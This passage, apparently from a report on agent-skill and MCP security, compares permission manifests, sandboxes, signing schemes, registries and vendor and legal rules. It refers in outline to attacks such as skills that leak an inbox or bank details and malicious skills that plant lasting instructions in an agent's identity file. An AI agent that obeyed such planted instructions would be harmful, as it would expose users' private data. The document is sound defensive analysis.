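*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) deals more directly with the fact that a skill is partly text. It splits a skill's behaviour into what its scripts do and what the model does after reading it. For the scripts, software computes every effect the code could have and compares those effects with the manifest. If a script downloads more code and runs it, the possible effects are unlimited and the proof should fail.

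Metere treats the model as an adversary that might request anything, rather than attempting such an analysis of it. The method relies on the host to intercept every tool call and reject any that needs an undeclared permission. Another check searches all short sequences of calls for one that breaks the rules. Ten permissions and eight calls give 11⁸ sequences, or about 214 million, which a computer can search.

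Metere proves that every permission that appears in a session is also in the manifest. The email skill that forwards the whole inbox meets this condition, because it uses only the permissions that sending an email requires. A skill that declares every permission also meets it. Metere accepts this on the grounds that reviewers can see an excessive declaration, although few Android users read the permissions their apps declare. Even if the proofs for `expense-summary` and `currency-rates` were both correct, the supplier would still get the bank details.

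These proofs could still save reviewers a good deal of work, since someone who trusted the analysis could read a ten-line manifest instead of a thousand lines of Python. For the model's actions, though, the protection comes from the host's check on each call, which the host can make without any proof.

### Does a sandbox still need a declaration?

Declarations may seem unnecessary if the host provides the protection. The MCP maintainers say guarantees should come from sandboxes and network controls, and report that many developers of autonomous agents rely on sandboxing instead of labels and prompts. The argument for sandboxing is strong. If a sandbox blocks every address except GitHub's, the limit holds whether or not the skill is malicious and whatever text persuaded the model, so the host doesn't have to work out which skill caused an action. Detection software offers no comparable guarantee.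 Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate that would be a failing grade in web security.

But somebody has to decide that GitHub is the right address. A sandbox with the same settings for every skill would have to let a research skill open any website and let a deployment skill use cloud passwords, and the release-notes skill would get both. To set tighter limits, the host needs information about each skill, and it has only a few places to get it:

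- The user could write the limits by hand, but few users know what a skill needs.
- The host could block everything and ask about each new file or address, which leads to many prompts.
- The host could watch a trial run, which shows what the agent used but not what it needed, and misses anything the trial didn't reach.
- The author could declare the limits. The author usually knows the most about the skill, but may be careless or dishonest.

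The last of these takes the least work, and the host can use an author's declaration without trusting the author. The host can set a strict default for all skills and let a declaration tighten it automatically. A false declaration then gives an attacker no more access than the default. If a skill needs more than the default allows, the host shows the request to the user or to a company's reviewer, so the author has a reason to ask for it accurately. This would work less well if most useful skills asked for unlimited access, as happened with Chrome extensions that asked to read every website.

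Declarations could also help a host control combinations of tools. The MCP maintainers quote a reader of Willison's newsletter who proposed labelling tools that read private data, take in untrusted content or can send data out. The host would never allow all three in one sequence of actions, or would at least ask the user first. In the invoice example, the host would stop before opening the supplier's address, because the agent would already have read both private data and an outside document.

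A host with a sandbox could apply this rule with little help from authors. It already controls which files and addresses each tool can reach, so it can work out two of the labels itself, and it can treat anything from outside as untrusted. The harder problem is how often people would be interrupted. The release-notes skill reads outsiders' text and contacts GitHub every time it runs, so a developer whose token also gave access to private repositories would get a prompt on every run. A token limited to the public project would avoid most of these prompts, provided the sandbox also blocked the agent from the developer's other folders.

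## Who can still add the missing properties, and what are they trying?

A sandbox can enforce the permissions an extension's author declares only if authors have an agreed format for declaring them. The Agentic AI Foundation could define that format for both skills and MCP tools, but it can't make any host read the declarations. A registry can refuse an upload, and a company that makes an agent or an operating system can block an extension from running. None of them controls every way a skill can reach a user.

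### What the foundation can decide

On October 22, 2026, Anthropic transferred the Agent Skills name, logo, GitHub organisation and domain to the foundation. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies will maintain the format as individuals. Anthropic proposed that they start by numbering releases, creating a formal proposal process and writing security guidance for skill authors and users. This roadmap mentions neither permissions nor signing, and the foundation doesn't appear to have announced a decision on either since.

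The proposal process may matter most. *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class* (2026), from George Washington University's open-source office (GW OSPO), reports that in August people who wanted to change the format had to post in a GitHub discussion thread, and the project had no technical charter or release schedule. GW OSPO expected that setting conventions early would be simpler than retrofitting them across millions of files later. A formal process gives anyone who wants a permissions block a way to propose one and get a decision. Security guidance will probably change less, since developers often ignore optional advice, as Carlini and colleagues found with Chrome extensions.

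The foundation does have one way to put pressure on hosts, because it owns the name and logo and could reserve them for hosts that pass a conformance test. Google's compatibility rules similarly require phone makers to enforce every Android permission. The roadmap doesn't include a conformance test, and a company could still load skills without using the name.

The foundation may also be able to coordinate its projects. David Soria Parra, a lead maintainer of MCP, is now one of the two lead maintainers of Agent Skills, which could make it easier to give both formats the same vocabulary for permissions. On the same day, Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that it was taking on OpenSandbox, Alibaba's platform for running agents' code in isolation. The foundation therefore looks after Agent Skills, MCP and software that could enforce limits on both, although the announcement describes no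 plan to connect them.

Six open proposals would add to or change the risk labels in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), including one on trust and sensitivity. According to the charter for MCP's Tool Annotations Interest Group, the group will look for a coherent way to combine them and consider whether servers should label the results of a call as well as the tool. Labeling results could help a host keep private data, untrusted content and outside communication apart, because an email tool may return a newsletter on one call and a password-reset message on the next. But the server would write these labels too, so they would still be hints, and the group can only recommend changes.

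### Manifests that outsiders have added

Anyone can design a fuller manifest and hope that hosts adopt it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has designed one for skills, the *Universal Skill Format v1.0*. In its header, an author lists the files a skill may read and write, the network addresses it may contact, the tools it may call and whether it may use the shell. The header also has fields for a signature, a digest and the result of a security scan. *ASXP*, by a developer called tro0918, proposes leaving SKILL.md unchanged and putting permissions in a second file, `asxp.json`.

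Two other projects cover signing but not permissions. Jeff Dickey, creator of the tool installer mise, announced the first in jdx.dev's *Introducing packslip* (2026). A packslip is a signed list of files that a software vendor publishes with each release, and it can include skills that teach an agent to use that software. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes the second, a signature file that covers everything else in a skill's folder.

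| Format | Permissions it declares | What the publisher signs | What happens in a host that doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's format | Files, network addresses, tools, shell | The skill, as a recommendation | The host ignores the limits |
| ASXP | Named permissions, such as `orders.read` | No signature described | The host ignores `asxp.json` |
| packslip | None | The list of files in a release | The host loads files that the installer has already checked |
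| NVIDIA's signatures | None | The whole folder | The host ignores the signature |

The permissions in OWASP's format and ASXP therefore fail open in every host that hasn't added support for them. tro0918 presents this compatibility as an advantage, and it does let authors adopt ASXP without losing users. ASXP's tool also marks an update as needing approval if the new version declares more permissions. But a digest without a signature detects only accidental damage or careless tampering, because an attacker who alters the package can compute new digests.

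OWASP's permissions are the most detailed. For example, a skill's author can forbid any changes to SOUL.md, MEMORY.md and AGENTS.md, files that tell some agents how to behave in later sessions. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) describes malicious skills that plant instructions in an agent's identity file, which remain there after the user uninstalls the skill. However, a host would struggle to check the signature, because OWASP places the signature and digest inside the header without defining which bytes they cover. Two hosts could therefore get different results for the same skill. All of the format's validation rules are recommendations.

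packslip avoids the problem of unsupportive hosts because the installer does the checking before the agent is involved. mise verifies the signature, downloads the skill from the exact commit named in the signed list and, if the user opts in, links it into the folder where the agent looks for skills. The agent needs no changes. If a vendor publishes a tool from `github.com/jdx/hk`, mise expects a signature from that repository, so the user doesn't have to find a key.

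mise also remembers which workflow signed the first version. It disregards the release tag, which should avoid most of the false alarms that Santos-Grueiro found when comparing full signing identities. mise refuses a later release from a different signer, or one that has lost its build provenance, until a person agrees. Like pnpm's optional rule, this one would sometimes stop an honest maintainer.

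Dickey acknowledges that a packslip can't show whether a skill gives an agent good instructions. A company can partly fill this gap by appointing a "stamper", a reviewer or scanning service that signs a list of approved releases. mise will then install only releases on that list. This ties the reviewer's judgement to an exact set of files, and the skill's author doesn't have to declare anything.

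NVIDIA's signatures require more effort from users, who have to install a separate program, obtain NVIDIA's certificate and run a command on the skill's folder. The strict version of the check fails if anyone has added a file since NVIDIA signed the skill. An attacker could still delete the signature, so NVIDIA tells users to confirm that it is there, which works for people who already know that NVIDIA signs its skills.

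There is little evidence of adoption. mise prefers packslip for new tools, but Dickey develops both. When packslip launched in September 2026, 86.5% of mise's tools came through two older methods. tro0918 calls ASXP an open proposal. OWASP lists OpenClaw, Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and VS Code as compatible with its format, which probably means only that they can load the file.

### Docker's permissions for a whole container

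Docker, which makes widely used software for packaging programs as container images, has gone further with its Sandbox Kit Spec. Agentic AI Foundation's *Docker Sandbox Kit Spec* describes version 3, in which a Kit is an image that contains an agent, or tools to add to one, along with a list of requests for network addresses, credentials, storage and so on. The host approves or refuses each request. If it refuses one that the Kit marks as required, the Kit doesn't start. Because the list is part of the image, a signature on the image also covers the permissions.

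The network rules can allow some actions at an address and block others. In Docker's example, an agent may open pull requests on GitHub but not delete repositories. Rules this precise could confine the release-notes skill to one project, which the `api.github.com` line in its illustrative manifest couldn't. A proxy outside the container can also hold the GitHub token, so the agent never has a copy to leak.

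The host can compare the permissions a new version requests with those the user has already approved. If the new version requests no more than those, the host can install it without asking. If it requests more permissions or removes a ban, the host has to stop for approval. Loaders that reinstall every skill at launch have no equivalent check.

A Kit's limits apply to the whole container, so every skill inside it shares the same access. The rules would stop a malicious skill from contacting a new server but not from misusing a service the agent needs. Adoption is also early. Docker's own sandbox is the first software to meet the specification, and Docker labels Kits as Early Access. The company has worked with AWS, Datadog, OpenClaw, Snyk and others on Kits for their tools, and has promised to submit the specification to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, another standards body.

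Competing formats could cause mistakes as well as extra work. In Docker's rules, a ban overrides a permission. OWASP's example permits one network address and bans `"*"`, meaning everything, which makes sense only if the permission overrides the ban. If a conversion tool copied that example word for word into a Docker Kit, the skill would lose all network access. The reverse mistake would be worse, because a host that applied OWASP's order to a Kit could lift a ban that the Kit's author had relied on.

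### Registries can refuse an upload but not a download

Registries began with few checks. The official MCP registry verifies who controls a name but not what a server does, and ClawHub required little of publishers before the ClawHavoc attacks. Some registries now show more information. On skills.sh, for example, *codex-cli* (2026) displays a Snyk warning dated May 3 because the skill's instructions include a mode that gives the agent full access to the system. Such a warning helps users who read it, but it can't cover later changes to the instructions.

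In *feat(capabilities): Initial capability manifest support (legacy + map)*, vincentkoc proposed that the ClawHub registry accept, check and display a list of what each skill can do, with strict enforcement to come later. In the earlier adoption formula, this would raise *p* before *q*, the order that breaks the fewest installs. The proposal was still open in March 2026.

Another registry, Tank, scores skills from 0 to 10. A skill gets one point if its author declares any permissions, and two more if Tank's software finds no undeclared permissions in the code. An author who requests every permission gets all three points, while one whose skill needs none gets only two for submitting an empty list. This rewards the same over-requesting that researchers found in Android apps. Tank could correct this by accepting an empty list as a declaration and deducting points for permissions that the code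 doesn't use.

Registries tied to a particular product can require more. Atlassian's *RFC-137-A*, a proposal for the company's app platform, would have developers put a skill inside an app whose manifest lists permissions such as `read:jira-work`. In the first version, a skill could depend only on tools from the same app. Atlassian's software would validate the package when the developer deployed it and when a customer installed it. Atlassian can impose these rules because it runs both the skills registry and the platform that the tools depend on.

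A registry that rejected every skill without a permissions block would protect only the people who kept using it, and users can install ordinary skills without it. GitHub's command-line program installs a skill directly from a repository into Copilot, Claude Code, Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI or Antigravity, and GitHub (2026) describes an option to update all of a user's skills without prompting. OpenAI's installer for Codex can also download skills from other repositories.

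GitHub is in some ways better placed than the skills registries. It supplies an installer for six competing agents and hosts many of the repositories that people install from, so it could ask for a declaration or compare digests during installation. People could still copy a folder by hand, but fewer would if the installer were easier.

Employers can close these routes for their own staff. Jones reports that people at the marketing company Brainlabs review employees' skills before distributing them, and that engineers at Block share an internal marketplace of hundreds of skills. A company with a catalogue like this could require a permissions block for every entry without waiting for the foundation to define one, although skill authors would have to rewrite the blocks if the official version differed.

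### What Microsoft requires on Windows

Microsoft has announced the strictest rules for MCP servers. *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) says that a server would need a code signature to appear in the Windows registry of MCP servers, and could not change its tool definitions while running. Users would control each server's privileges through declared permissions. Fixed definitions would prevent the kind of mid-session switch described in *SchemaCaps*, and signatures would let Microsoft revoke a server it found to be malicious.

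Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* announced a public preview of the registry in November 2025. Microsoft now runs registered servers in a separate session by default, with access only to approved resources. The session has its own user account, similar to Android's approach, so a server doesn't automatically get the user's access to files.

Microsoft has so far chosen to exclude servers that don't fit this design. MCP bundles, a common way to package a server for installation, don't work in the separate session. According to Microsoft, they are unavailable through the registry by default, and developers who want to test them have to reduce the protections. Microsoft could exclude them because few people depended on the registry when it made the rule.

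The rules don't cover servers that don't go through the registry, so they don't protect a coding agent that starts a local server as an ordinary program, as hosts commonly do under MCP's stdio method. As of May 2026, Microsoft still labelled the registry a prerelease product that might change substantially, and had documented little of how Windows validates hosts, records consent and enforces access. Researchers at the security company Origin had to reverse-engineer the software to find out, so outsiders can't easily check how much of the 2025 list Microsoft has implemented.

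### How OpenAI added skill permissions and then loosened them

In early 2026, OpenAI's developers gave Codex a permissions block for skills. They put it in `openai.yaml`, an optional file in the skill's folder, so the SKILL.md header didn't have to change. *feat(skills): add permission profiles from openai.yaml metadata* let a skill's author request network access, list files to read or write, and, on a Mac, request access to the calendar or other apps. The developers planned to connect these requests to Codex's sandbox in a later change.

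If Codex couldn't read the file, it logged a warning and loaded the skill with no permissions block. According to a comment in the code, optional metadata "should not block loading SKILL.md". This is reasonable for an icon, which the same file can specify, but a typo in the icon's entry could also remove a restriction.

At first, an empty permissions list (`permissions: {}`) gave a skill a read-only sandbox. Celia Chen's change #13061 made an empty list equivalent to having no list, which Chen considered more intuitive. As a result, an author could no longer use an empty list to ask for tighter limits than the user's own settings. *fix(core): skip exec approval for permissionless skill scripts* lets scripts from a skill that declares nothing run inside the session's existing sandbox without an extra prompt. The sandbox still protects the user, but an author whose skill works within it has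 no reason to declare anything.

On March 27, OpenAI removed the Mac permissions, which *permissions: remove macOS seatbelt extension profiles* calls "a capability we no longer want to expose". By May, OpenAI's documentation for skills described only three things in `openai.yaml`: display details, rules for starting the skill, and tool dependencies. OpenAI may have kept the file and network permissions in the code without documenting them.

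A skill's author can list as a dependency any MCP server that the skill needs. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, Codex can by default offer to install the server if it is missing. The author has a documented way to request more tools, but no documented way to limit what the skill does with them.

OpenAI now lets users and administrators set the limits instead, by writing permission profiles that list which files Codex may read or change and which web domains it may contact. The operating system enforces these profiles. *Codex Permission Profiles*, a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the example of blocking every file whose name ends in `.env`, where developers often store passwords. The limits also work on skills that declare nothing, but they are the same for every skill, whether or not it needs the network, unless the user switches profiles between tasks.

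Even this change has to coexist with older settings. According to OpenAI's documentation on permission profiles, if any loaded configuration file contains the old sandbox setting, Codex uses that setting and ignores the profiles. A forgotten line can therefore undo a user's new limits. Administrators can prevent this with a list of allowed profiles, which takes priority.

Codex can also block tools that an app labels as destructive, which helps if the labels are accurate. According to AgentOps' *Codex Skill API Contract*, Codex doesn't read `allowed-tools`. Dreadnode, another agent platform, passes the list to the model as advice but doesn't enforce it.

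OWASP wants software to go further and reject any unsigned skill. Its guide includes sample manifests for several products, some with signature and permission settings, but the products don't necessarily enforce these settings. For example, the VS Code sample lists permissions, although VS Code has no permission model for extensions.

### What governments can require

NIST, the US standards agency, writes voluntary guidance, so it can't compel hosts or authors to adopt a manifest. The guidance becomes binding only if a law, a contract or a government purchaser requires it.

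From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, will require companies that sell software in the EU to ship it with secure default settings, protect programs and configuration from unauthorised changes, and keep a list of its components. A company that sells an agent could use signature checks to help protect extensions from tampering. But the Act sets security goals and doesn't prescribe a particular signature or a permissions manifest.

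Many skills will probably fall outside the Act. It largely exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, which would exclude most skills that people share for free. It also defines software as computer code, so a skill that contains only written instructions may not count as software even though an agent acts on it. The Act would then affect such a skill only through the duties it places on the company that sells the agent.
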